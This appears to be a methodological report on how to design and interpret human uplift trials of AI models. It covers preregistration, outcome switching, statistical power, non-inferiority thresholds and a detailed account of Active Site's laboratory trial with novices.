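These changes often, but not always, make the results look better. In the studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, a median of 50% of the changes favoured statistically significant results, though this is probably an underestimate because auditors often couldn't tell which way a change had gone. Prieto and colleagues cite one audit in which 19 of 23 assessable changes favoured significance. In the cancer trials, only 6 of 16 did. Some of the other changes probably came from careless record-keeping rather than an attempt to improve the result.

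Chen and colleagues also found that odds ratios were, on average, 16% more favourable to the treatment in trials with a changed outcome (95% confidence interval 4% to 27%). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the difference shrank to 4%, with a confidence interval that included zero, when the researchers left out trials with more than two arms. The trials that switched outcomes were also less likely to use any form of intention-to-treat analysis, so other faults may explain part of the difference, although it persisted after the researchers adjusted for several of them.

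Industry funding doesn't seem to explain much of the outcome switching in medicine. Nine of the studies in Jones and colleagues' review compared switching in trials with and without industry funding. Eight found no significant difference, and the ninth found that switching was less common in industry-funded trials. This is only mildly reassuring about AI developers, because drug companies have to submit their plans and data to regulators who check them.

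### Does registration prevent switching?

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from large heart trials funded by the US government. Kaplan and Irvin, cited by Pang and colleagues, found that 17 of 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) published after 2000, when registration had become standard. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is what one would expect if researchers had previously been choosing among outcomes.

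But ordinary care for heart disease also improved over those decades, so a new treatment had less room to do better. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Registration probably accounts for some of the fall, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from these other explanations.

Vaccaro cites similar evidence from psychology, where several studies found that preregistered experiments reported smaller effects and more null results than other experiments did. But careful researchers may be more likely to preregister, and they might have reported smaller effects anyway.

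Registration hasn't eliminated switching, since the medical audits found it in trials that all had registry entries. Registration makes switching possible to detect, but this discourages researchers only if somebody checks the entry. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of medical journals' reviewers in which only 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years.

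Journals may reduce outcome switching a little by requiring registration. In *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture*, outcomes differed from the registered ones in 13 of 38 papers (34%) in journals that required registration, compared with 19 of 33 (58%) in journals that didn't. The sample is small, and stricter journals may attract better trials.

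In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked the outcomes reported in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks against the trial's protocol or registry entry. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting guideline under which researchers should declare any change to their outcomes. The team sent the journal a correction letter whenever the outcomes didn't match, and 58 of the 67 trials needed one. This rate is much higher than the one in three from other audits because the team also counted secondary outcomes and undeclared additions. The journals published only 23 of the letters.

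Some editors defended the papers. One reply quoted in *COMPare* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong", and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The first point is true, but it doesn't justify leaving a change unreported, because CONSORT allows researchers to change an outcome after the trial has started as long as they say so in the paper.

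Comparing a paper with its registration by hand is slow, which is one reason reviewers rarely do it. Cummins and colleagues built RegCheck, a free tool that finds matching passages in the two documents and uses a language model to judge whether they agree. It shows the original text next to each judgement so that users can check it. Tools like this could make routine checks practical for journals, or for anyone reviewing a developer's safety evidence.

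### Preregistration in human-computer interaction

Much of the research on how people use AI appears at conferences on human-computer interaction. Pang and colleagues searched all 2,874 papers published from 2018 to 2021 at CHI, the field's leading conference, and found working links to preregistrations in only 32 (1.11%). Another six linked to pages that were empty or didn't exist. The figure is low partly because CHI also publishes interview studies and descriptions of new devices, which researchers seldom preregister.

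The 32 papers had 47 preregistrations between them, and 45 of these differed from the paper in some way. Only one paper followed its plan exactly. Of the other 31, three disclosed all the differences.

These figures aren't comparable with the one-in-three rate in medicine, because Pang and colleagues counted any difference in the questions, variables, design, sampling or analysis, whereas the medical audits mostly counted changes to the primary outcome. Some of the differences were still serious. One team planned to recruit 120 people and recruited 50. Another organised its paper around five hypotheses that weren't in its preregistration. A third team said it had preregistered an analysis when it hadn't. Pang and colleagues also cite a study of 27 papers that a leading psychology journal had marked as preregistered. All 27 departed from their plans, and only one explained why.

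Preregistration at CHI has become more common since then. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues read random samples of papers that collected or analysed data, and found preregistrations in none of 118 from 2017 and 7 of 127 (6%) from 2022. Because the sample is small, the true figure for 2022 could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. In *Embracing Transparency* (2024), early-career researchers still described preregistration as unusual in HCI. One thought somebody had to approve the plan before data collection, which is true of registered reports but not of ordinary preregistration.

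Searches found no counts of outcome switching from 2023 to 2026, and no audit comparing registered with published outcomes in AI trials. The rate of outcome switching in AI studies is therefore unknown. It could be substantial, since medical researchers still change about a quarter to a third of primary outcomes after two decades of mandatory registration. AI researchers also tend to have more outcomes to choose from, because software records every click, message and pause.

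Jason Collins, who works on using AI to improve financial decisions, criticized the field in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (2025). After reading hundreds of experimental papers, Collins described almost no preregistration, small samples and flexible analyses, with open data for fewer than 10% of the papers. When Collins emailed researchers for their data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, and most of the others never replied.

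This is one reader's experience, and Collins didn't choose the papers at random or publish a count, but it fits the figures from CHI. Collins also points out that psychologists discovered many of their false results by repeating old experiments, while an AI study may depend on a custom-built model or interface that outsiders can't easily recreate. If few people will repeat a study, a record of what the researchers planned is one of the few ways to check it.

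### Vague plans and late plans

Critics of registration have a good case that many registered plans are too vague to prevent anything. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* (2018), auditors couldn't compare outcomes in 13% of 413 trials because the registered outcome was too poorly specified. One of the CHI plans promised to test for a "significant difference" between two conditions without naming a statistical test. A vague plan can be worse than none if readers trust the result more because it is labeled "preregistered".

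Researchers can also register after they know the results. Of the 559 published trials that Chen and colleagues began with, 92 (16.5%) were registered only after the study was complete, 74 had no clear primary outcome in the registry, and four were not registered at all. So about 30% of the trials had no clear primary outcome registered before the study ended. An early registration date can also mislead, because researchers sometimes add the outcomes later. Of 346 trials in the 2018 audit that were first registered at ClinicalTrials.gov, 19 listed original outcomes that the researchers had entered at least 30 days after the registration date.

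Vague plans and late registration are easier to fix than outcome switching itself. A registry or journal can reject a plan that doesn't give a threshold and a time for the primary outcome, and it can check whether each entry was made before the first participant joined. *Principles and Guidelines* reserves a separate level of evidence for studies in which an independent party has confirmed that the registration is complete and predates data collection.

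It is harder to stop researchers from running a private pilot, seeing which outcome changes, and then registering that one for the main trial. This is legitimate and often sensible if the main trial uses new participants, because a chance result in the pilot probably won't recur. It becomes a problem if the researchers add the pilot data to the final results, or run several "pilots" and present the best one as the trial. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilots, including how many prompts and models they tried. Researchers can still lie on the form, but colleagues or saved files could reveal the lie.

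### Does registration suit exploratory work?

Some researchers object that uplift studies are too new for fixed plans. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a test of a protocol on volunteers and concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". It argues that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies, and that the researchers learned a surprising amount by watching how volunteers used the AI.

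There is a strong case for observation, because reviewers who read the transcripts of Active Site's trial learned why the models had failed to help, which they could not have learned from a p-value. But developers also use uplift results to decide whether to release a model, so someone has to judge whether a gap like 40% against 24% could be due to chance. Researchers can serve both purposes in one study if they register one main comparison and explore the rest of the data freely.

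Registration doesn't require a hypothesis test either. Vaccaro points out that researchers can register an estimate and its confidence interval, or a prediction and the method for scoring it. They can also report unexpected discoveries if they label them as exploratory, which only tells readers that the researchers weren't looking for them in advance. In a safety study, an unplanned observation may be the most important finding. If the model gave one participant dangerous help in a way that nobody had foreseen, the developer should act on it without waiting for a second trial.

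Researchers who expect to make changes can register the rules for making them. Vaccaro gives the example of setting a rule beforehand for adjusting the difficulty of tasks if a pilot shows they are too hard or too easy. In the yeast trial, the researchers could register a rule that if fewer than 10% of people in a pilot succeed, everyone in the main trial will get two days instead of one. This would let them adjust the deadline while showing readers that they didn't choose it to suit the final results.

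### Changing a plan openly

Researchers can amend a preregistered plan or depart from it, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial. Some people hesitate to preregister because they fear being stuck with a bad plan, and one researcher in *Embracing Transparency* believed that nobody can alter a method after preregistering it. A useful amendment gives the date, the reason and whether anyone had seen results by arm. If the primary outcome changes after someone has seen those results, *Principles and Guidelines* calls for both the original and the modified analysis.

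Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues had to change their planned analysis in their own study of CHI papers. They had planned to compare 2017 with 2022 using a standard test for proportions, but that test is unreliable when a proportion is close to 0% or 100%, as many of theirs were. Following the plan would have made the study worse, so they switched to a method that works in those cases. They listed the change in a supplement, so readers can check the reason.

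*Must AI Spell It Out?*, a recent experiment on how people understand an AI's alerts when time is short, has a supplement (2026) that lists every reported analysis and whether it was preregistered. The researchers had departed from their registered rules for excluding data, so they reran the main analyses on the two datasets those rules would have produced. The improvements in detection and speed remained in both datasets, and a third measure still showed no reliable difference. The researchers also reported that one result was the opposite of what they had predicted.

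Uplift researchers will often need to amend their registrations because providers change their models. Suppose a provider replaces the model halfway through the yeast trial. The researchers could stop, carry on with the new version, or analyse the two halves separately, and there are reasonable arguments for each. They should choose before anyone looks at the results by arm, and add a dated record of the decision to the registration. If they wait until they know that the first half showed no uplift and the second half did, readers can't tell whether they based the choice on the model change or on the results.

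## How small are the studies, and what can a null result support?

An uplift study can follow its registered plan exactly and still have too few participants to answer its question. Small trials often miss real effects and exaggerate many of those they find. The yeast trial has only about a 40% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 24% to 40%, a gap of 16 percentage points. The observed gap usually has to be at least 18 points to be statistically significant, which is already wider than the true gap. If the trial were repeated many times, the significant results would show an average gap of about 25 points.

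The exaggeration is worse when the true effect is small. If the AI adds only 5 points, the same trial will show a significant uplift about one time in twelve, and the measured gap in those cases will average about 21 points, roughly four times the true effect. Anyone who reads only the significant results will think the AI is far more helpful, or far more dangerous, than it is.

In 2015, a large project repeated published psychology experiments. According to Vaccaro, 97% of the originals had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did, and the effects were about half as large. Small samples and selective reporting both contributed. Newer replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find less than half the original effect, so *Principles and Guidelines* advises caution about any single AI trial.

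### How many people take part

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials in which people made a series of decisions, some with an algorithm's recommendation and some without. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each. More than half of the trials were medical, and three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios. The review left out writing and other creative tasks, so it doesn't cover studies in which people draft plans with a chatbot. An AI research tool extracted the data. Wang checked it by hand and corrected the number of participants in 71 cases.

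These trials are more informative than the number of people suggests because each participant makes many decisions. A trial with the median figures would have about 2,500 decisions. If decisions by the same person are as alike as classmates' results in the earlier cluster-randomization example (*ρ* = 0.1), those 2,500 carry as much information as about 670 independent decisions. But in many safety studies each participant does one long task, so 89 people produce only 89 results.

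Studies in human-computer interaction are often small. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, used a language model to extract statistics from papers published at the CHI conference between 2019 and 2023. The median sample was 50 people in studies that compared separate groups, and 28.5 in studies where the same people tried every condition. A medium-sized effect at CHI was about 0.44 standard deviations. A study with 25 people in each of two groups has about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size.

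Smaller studies at CHI also reported larger effects, with a correlation of −0.29 between sample size and effect size in studies with separate groups. Exaggeration would produce this pattern, but Ortloff and colleagues note that some papers give effect sizes only for significant results. Researchers who expect a large effect may also reasonably recruit fewer people.

Few of these researchers use a power analysis to calculate how many participants they need. Ortloff and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI used one. For research on usable security and privacy in 2020 and 2021, Ortloff, Tiefenau and Smith report a figure of 8 of 74 in *I have the (Developer) Power!*. Martius, Struck and colleagues (2026) report in *PowerMeter* that the practice is still rare.

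Some researchers calculate a study's statistical power afterwards and report that it was low. *It makes you think* (2025), which tested whether short critiques of AI suggestions help people think critically at work, had 12 people per condition. This gave it 47% power to detect a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect would have had to be 1.2 for the study to reach 80% power. The effects it observed on its questionnaires were between 0.45 and 0.49. About 26 people per condition would have given it 80% power to detect a large effect, but the paper says that recruiting them would have cost too much.

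The hardest part of a power analysis is deciding which effect the study needs to detect. Martius and colleagues asked 60 computer science students to plan a study with either G\*Power, a standard program, or ChatGPT. Of the 29 who used G\*Power, 14 entered all the settings correctly, compared with 30 of the 31 who used ChatGPT. But ChatGPT often used an effect of 0.5 standard deviations and gave a made-up justification for it. The model was GPT-4o, and newer ones would probably do better. Even so, no software can calculate from a study's design how much uplift would be dangerous.

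### Biosecurity studies

Some of the best-known studies of biological misuse had very few participants. RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared 15 teams. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 100 people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was a pilot with ten people.

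Amazon has since run a much bigger study, in which 527 people with limited training wrote plans in a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The table includes only those for the biological scenario.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
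|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning with the internet, with or without an LLM | No significant difference in the viability of the plans (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Written answers using the internet, with or without GPT-4 | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, not significant |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices | A harmless laboratory procedure using the internet, with or without ChatGPT o1 | 3 of 5 with AI and 1 of 5 without finished at the first attempt |
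| *LLM Novice Uplift*, 2026 | Novices | Computer-based problems using the internet, with or without LLMs | 4.16 times as accurate with LLMs (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 139 people with some biology education | Written plans using a search engine or an unreleased model | No material uplift |

The RAND result is weak evidence of safety, even for the models of summer 2023 that the teams used. A trial that splits 15 teams as evenly as possible has 80% power only for effects larger than about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large. The p-value of 0.64 shows that the difference between the arms was unremarkable for a trial of this size, not that the true effect was small.

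With five people per arm, the Los Alamos pilot could reach significance only if the arms differed by at least four people. The observed gap of 40 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −16 to +73, so AI could have moderately hindered novices or greatly expanded what they can do. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished the procedure. Laboratory tests confirmed the intended product for three of the four with AI and two of the three without. Experts also gave participants brief guidance when they got stuck, which may have helped the control arm catch up. Romero-Severson and colleagues presented the study as a pilot and said it lacked the statistical power for significant results.

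The study of computer-based problems has a much clearer result, with even the lower end of its confidence interval well above a doubling of accuracy. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so *LLM Novice Uplift* concludes that people were not getting the most out of the systems. The study is strong evidence of uplift on those problems, but not at a laboratory bench, where Active Site's trial with 153 beginners had a different result.

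Developers' own trials can be just as small. Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5 included one with five teams and one with ten chemists. If all five teams in a trial fail at a task, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is still 45%. If ten people working alone all fail, the bound is 26%.

### How a correction can hide a warning

OpenAI measured several outcomes for both experts and students, at several stages of the task. To guard against chance findings, it applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the usual threshold of 0.05 falls to 0.005, so a p-value of 0.02 is no longer significant. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift and that the gains were not statistically significant after the correction.

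The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) argued in *When looked at carefully, OpenAI's new study on GPT-4 and bioweapons is deeply worrisome* that the correction was too strict for a study meant to detect danger. He also found the experts' results alarming.

Both sides have a point, because the right correction depends on which mistake would be worse. A company that tests ten outcomes and advertises the best one should have to correct for the other nine. But OpenAI described its study as groundwork for an early warning system, where a false alarm may lead to a second study or a delayed release, while a missed alarm could contribute to a catastrophe. Marcus has the better argument for that purpose. The correction doesn't reduce the experts' 0.88-point gain, and the reasonable response to a possible warning is to test more people.

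Amazon's study shows how hard it can be for a large study to confirm an uplift. Gupta and colleagues divided participants into three groups. The first wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. The second only wrote a plan without the model, and the third used the model from the start. Experts then scored each stage of each plan on several scales, without knowing which plans had involved the model.

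A gain on any of these scales counted as "material" uplift only if it was significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological scenario showed material uplift. In the chemical scenario, the model helped people revise the operational side of their plans, but the technical side did not improve. Amazon added safeguards before release, and its follow-up tests no longer found material uplift.

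Setting these conditions beforehand is better than deciding afterwards what a result means, but each extra condition makes the study less likely to confirm a real uplift. In the biological scenario, the researchers compared 49 plans written with the model from the start against 90 written without it. A comparison that size has about 80% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation at p < 0.05. If they correct for 30 comparisons, the power falls to about 37%, and they then need a second significant result from the revised plans.

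The test of revised plans has a flaw that works in the opposite direction. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement people would have made by themselves on a second day counts as uplift. A fourth group that revised without AI would have fixed this.

### What would support a claim of safety?

A study can find no significant uplift without ruling out dangerous uplift. A non-significant result means the data would not be surprising if the AI made no difference. To support a safety claim, the data would have to be surprising if the AI made a *dangerous* difference. A study's data can easily be unsurprising under both assumptions.

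Medicine has a suitable design, the *non-inferiority trial*, which researchers use to show that a new treatment, such as a more convenient pill, is not much worse than the standard one. They decide in advance how much worse would be unacceptable, then claim success only if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large. For an AI model, they would set a threshold for dangerous uplift and claim safety only if the upper confidence bound on the uplift falls below it.

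Suppose experts decide before the yeast trial that an uplift of 20 percentage points would be unacceptable. The table shows how four possible results would bear on the two questions.

| 95% confidence interval for uplift | Statistically significant? | Does it support a claim of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to +34 points | No | No, because a dangerous uplift is still plausible |
| −6 to +10 points | No | Yes |
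| +3 to +13 points | Yes | Yes, because the uplift is real but below the threshold |
| +22 to +40 points | Yes | No, because the uplift is above the threshold |

The first row is the original result of the yeast trial. A developer could truthfully report either this result or the much more reassuring one in the second row as "no significant uplift". The third row would look worst in a press release, but it is better evidence of safety than the first.

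Non-inferiority testing also removes a developer's incentive to run small trials, because a small trial leaves the upper bound of the confidence interval too high for the developer to make its claim.

A developer that has to show separately that its model is below the danger threshold on each of ten outcomes needs no Bonferroni correction. If the model is dangerous on even one outcome, the test of that outcome has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. The developer does need a larger trial, because all ten outcomes have to pass.

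### How many people would it take?

Suppose a task is so hard that only 6% of novices succeed, and the researchers want to rule out that the AI doubles this rate. The number of people they need per arm is approximately:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × (ln *k*)²)

Here *p* is the success rate in both arms, assuming that the AI has no effect, and *k* is the ratio to be ruled out, in this case 2. The natural logarithm (ln) appears because the formula measures uplift as a ratio. The 1.645 comes from a 95% confidence bound, which is one-sided because only too large an uplift would count against the claim. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling if the AI has no effect. Filling in the numbers gives 6.18 × 1.88 ÷ (0.06 × 0.48), or about 400 people per arm.

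A trial with 50 people per arm would be far too small. If three people succeeded in each arm, the p-value would be 1. But the upper bound on the ratio of success rates would be about 3.7, so the trial couldn't rule out that the AI more than triples the rate.

The required number depends heavily on how often people succeed without AI and on how large an uplift the researchers want to rule out.

| Success rate without AI | To rule out a 50% increase | To rule out a doubling | To rule out a tripling |
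|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,700 per arm | 1,260 per arm | 500 per arm |
| 6% | 1,180 per arm | 400 per arm | 160 per arm |
| 12% | 550 per arm | 190 per arm | 75 per arm |
| 24% | 240 per arm | 80 per arm | 32 per arm |

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, because an easy task leaves little room for improvement. Such tasks are good for detecting a large uplift. But if the AI turns out not to help, hardly anyone in either arm will succeed, and the ratio of the two success rates will be very uncertain.

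Researchers need fewer people if they set the threshold in percentage points rather than as a ratio. Ruling out a six-point rise, from 6% to 12%, takes about 194 people per arm, roughly half as many as ruling out a doubling. A ratio threshold also moves with any error in the control arm's success rate, since doubling 6% gives 12% but doubling 4% gives only 8%. The choice should depend on the threat. If a certain number of newly capable people would be dangerous, percentage points make more sense than a ratio.

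### A large trial can still give false reassurance

Contamination shrinks the measured effect, so it can help a developer pass a non-inferiority test. Suppose an AI doubles the success rate, from 6% to 12%. If 30% of the control arm secretly use it and 20% of the AI arm never open it, the expected rates become 7.8% and 10.8%, a ratio of 1.4. A trial with 400 people per arm would then wrongly rule out a doubling about half the time, instead of the intended 5% of the time.

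If participants don't use or avoid AI as assigned, recruiting more people would make the problem worse, because the confidence interval would narrow around the wrong number. An intention-to-treat analysis doesn't solve this if the claim is about what people can do when they use the model. Researchers would need to report how many people in each arm used AI, and show that the interval's upper bound stays below the threshold after accounting for that use.

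A null result can also hide changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of an algorithm into an immediate effect, when someone first uses it, and a habituation effect, which comes from having used it before. Suppose an AI adds 10 points to people's accuracy on first use, but after a month they have stopped checking its answers and lose those 10 points. A trial that measures only the final week will find no effect, although a first-time user would benefit. Only 51 of the 274 trials in the review looked for such changes.

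### Who sets the threshold?

A non-inferiority claim depends on its threshold, and almost any model will pass if the developer chooses a generous one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks companies to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It also asks what would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered those conditions in advance. The standard is for benchmarks, but the same questions suit trials with people.

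In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues required a gain of 10% of the scale before they would confirm an uplift. They could have used the same threshold to test for safety, by checking whether the upper confidence bound on the gain fell below 10% on each scale. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 20% of the scale, then with 49 plans in one group and 90 in the other, the upper bound would be about six percentage points above the observed difference. A report might describe observed differences of zero and 5% both as "no material uplift", but only the first would rule out a 10% gain.

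*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) used a similar method to test whether people cooperate differently when they believe that one of their partners is an AI. It set the smallest difference worth caring about at 5 tokens, or 5% of what each player had to spend, and ran one test in each direction to see whether it could rule out a difference that large. With 236 group interactions, it could rule out effects larger than about 4 tokens. This null result is much more useful than "not significant" because readers know which effects it excludes.

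The study also ran into a common problem in planning its sample size. Its registration said that a pilot would determine the size, but the pilot found an effect so close to zero that detecting it would have required an unrealistically large sample. The researchers instead chose a sample large enough to detect a meaningful difference, and disclosed the change. Uplift researchers could avoid this problem by basing the sample size on the danger threshold from the start, since a small pilot gives only a very rough estimate of the effect.

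### Can researchers learn enough from fewer people?

A trial with 800 people is expensive, especially if each needs weeks in a laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer observation to significance tests partly because they expect uplift studies to be small and people to differ widely in aptitude and motivation. Their rule of thumb for the number of people in the AI arm is to divide 1 by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, this gives 100 people.

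The rule is meant to catch successes that happen only about 1% of the time. But if one person in 100 would succeed, a trial with 100 people has only a 63% chance of including even one success. Researchers would need about 300 people for a 95% chance, so observing a few people can't show that dangerous successes are rare. Differences between people also make a small group's results less reliable, which is another reason to recruit more.

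With *Bayesian* methods, researchers can report the probability that the uplift exceeds the danger threshold, which addresses decision-makers' question more directly. They start with a *prior*, a statement of how likely different effects seemed before the trial, and update it with the data. Ortloff and colleagues cite arguments that these methods suit the small studies common at CHI, but found signs of them in only 13 of 1,692 quantitative papers.

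In the yeast trial, a prior that treats all effects as equally likely gives about a 96% probability that the AI helps at all, and a 33% probability that it adds more than 20 points. These probabilities are much more informative than "not significant", and few people would release a dangerous model on those odds. But they depend on the prior. If researchers start by assuming that the effect is probably within 10 points of zero (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10), the probability of an uplift above 20 points falls to about 5%. A developer could choose that prior because it expects its model to be harmless. Researchers should therefore register the prior and show how the results change under others, including one chosen by somebody who expects the model to be dangerous.

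Scoring participants on a scale gives more information about each one than recording only whether they passed. If performance follows a bell curve and only the top 6% of people succeed, a pass-or-fail result carries about a quarter as much information as the underlying score, so a trial that records the score could need only a quarter as many people. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing a procedure into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. But partial progress may not lead to success. An AI could help everyone through the early steps and nobody through the last one, which would raise the average score without making a harmful outcome any more likely. It could also help a few talented people finish while barely changing the average.

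Laboratories could share the cost of a large trial by pooling their results. Eight laboratories with 50 people per arm could together reach the 400 per arm in the example, provided that they used the same task, outcome and model. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a consortium would run one or more large studies and then build cheaper benchmarks around the points where AI helped. The laboratories would have to work at about the same time so that they could test the same model, since an average across different models might not describe any of them. They would also have to commit to publishing every result, or the pooled estimate could leave out trials with unwelcome results.

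Graded outcomes and pooling look more promising than giving up on statistical tests. Researchers could use a graded score as a trial's primary outcome, preregister a limit on how much the AI may raise it, and report complete successes separately.

### Should uplift studies require p < 0.005?

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims, to guard against the opposite error of announcing an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects of AI, of which 100 are real, and each study has 80% power at the usual threshold of 0.05. They will find 80 real effects and 45 false ones, so 36% of their discoveries will be wrong. With a threshold of 0.005 and the same samples, they will find about 50 real effects and four or five false ones, so about 8% will be wrong.

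But they also miss 30 more of the real effects. To get back to 80% power, each study would need about 70% more people. The extra reliability may be worth it for a claim that a tutoring system improves learning, because schools could spend years and a lot of money acting on a false result.

In a study meant to detect danger, the stricter threshold would mostly suppress warnings. If the AI in the yeast trial really adds 16 points, a trial of that size has only about a 13% chance of reaching p < 0.005. The trials that reach it will show an average gap of about 31 points, nearly twice the true effect, so a stricter threshold also increases the exaggeration unless researchers recruit more people.

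*Principles and Guidelines* softens the rule by asking for exact p-values and confidence intervals, and for graded labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of "significant" and "not significant". A developer following this advice would have to report a possible danger at p = 0.02 as suggestive evidence and could not dismiss it as a null result. It would be reasonable to add safeguards or run a larger trial on suggestive evidence of danger, even where equally strong evidence of a benefit would not justify buying the product.

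The case for the stricter standard is stronger for claims of safety, because a mistaken one could do the most harm. If a developer had to rule out a doubling with a one-sided 99.5% bound instead of a 95% one, the trial in the example would need about 760 people per arm, almost twice as many.

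## What happened when a laboratory trial adopted the full set of safeguards?

Active Site's laboratory trial is the fullest attempt so far to run an uplift study like a clinical trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of making a virus. About half had only the internet, and the others also had the latest language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, hid the random assignment, kept assessors and analysts from knowing who had AI, and registered a detailed analysis plan before they saw any results split by group. These safeguards made the comparison about as fair as was practical, but only nine people reached the primary outcome, so the results provided little information about how much AI had changed participants' chances of reaching it.

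Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They started by learning to measure small volumes of liquid. The next three tasks, the core ones, were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The final task was to measure a quantity of RNA. The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

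Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Building a major biology benchmark can cost about as much. Righetti thinks the main obstacle to more such trials is a lack of people who can run them, not a lack of money.

### How the safeguards worked

An independent statistician assigned all 153 people to arms in a single batch after everyone had enrolled, so no recruiter could steer promising people into one arm. The assignment program took its random numbers from a public service of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The researchers registered in advance the times from which they would take the numbers, which prevented anyone from running the draw several times and keeping the split they liked best. An auditor can repeat the draw and check that it gives the same assignments. The statistician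 loaded the assignments directly into the study's database, which hid them from staff.

Each participant had a secret code for labelling samples and a nickname, such as "Wise Wolf", for everything else. Two couriers who knew which arm each participant was in collected the samples but had no part in designing the study, assessing the samples or analysing the data. Staff mixed samples from both arms into batches before testing them, so that a sample's arrival time would not reveal its arm. Most outcomes were instrument readings, which left assessors little room for judgement.

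Participants knew whether they had AI, but there is little sign that this discouraged people in the control arm. Twelve of them and 13 people in the AI arm left early or missed too many sessions, and the two arms reported similar effort and frustration.

The researchers lent all participants laptops and phones, and blocked chatbots and AI search summaries in the control arm. In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 control participants said they had never used AI during the study, four said they had used it once or occasionally, and seven didn't answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI didn't change any of the conclusions. If the seven who didn't answer had also used it, the total would be 11, or about 14% of the arm, though some participants may have used AI without admitting it.

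The analysis plan defined the estimand as the difference between the arms in the share of people who completed all three core tasks. People who left or broke the rules were still counted in the arm they had been randomly assigned to. Hong and colleagues registered the study before it began. They registered the full analysis plan after the study had started, but finished both the plan and the analysis code before unblinding, when they learned who was in which arm.

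One weakness is that the two arms worked in separate spaces. This stopped people from sharing AI advice, but any difference between the spaces, such as better equipment or more encouraging neighbours, would look like an effect of AI. It may also have made blinding harder. Only the couriers were supposed to know who was in which arm, but a safety officer who walked past a row of open chatbots could have guessed, and the paper reports no check of whether staff had guessed.

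### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 controls (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio, the AI group's success rate divided by the control group's, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, warns that one or two lucky participants could swing this result. If two more people in the AI group had completed the tasks, the ratio would have been about 1.2.

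| Task | With AI | Internet only | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

The p-values come from one-sided Fisher's exact tests, which test only for a benefit from AI. The 0.759 in the bottom row means that if AI made no difference, about three in four random splits of the nine overall successes would give the AI arm at least four of them. A two-sided test would roughly double most of the smaller p-values, and the one for growing cells would be about 0.10.

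The researchers had registered a one-sided test in advance. Such a test makes sense when the worry is that AI helps, and it let them plan for 75 people per arm instead of about 92.

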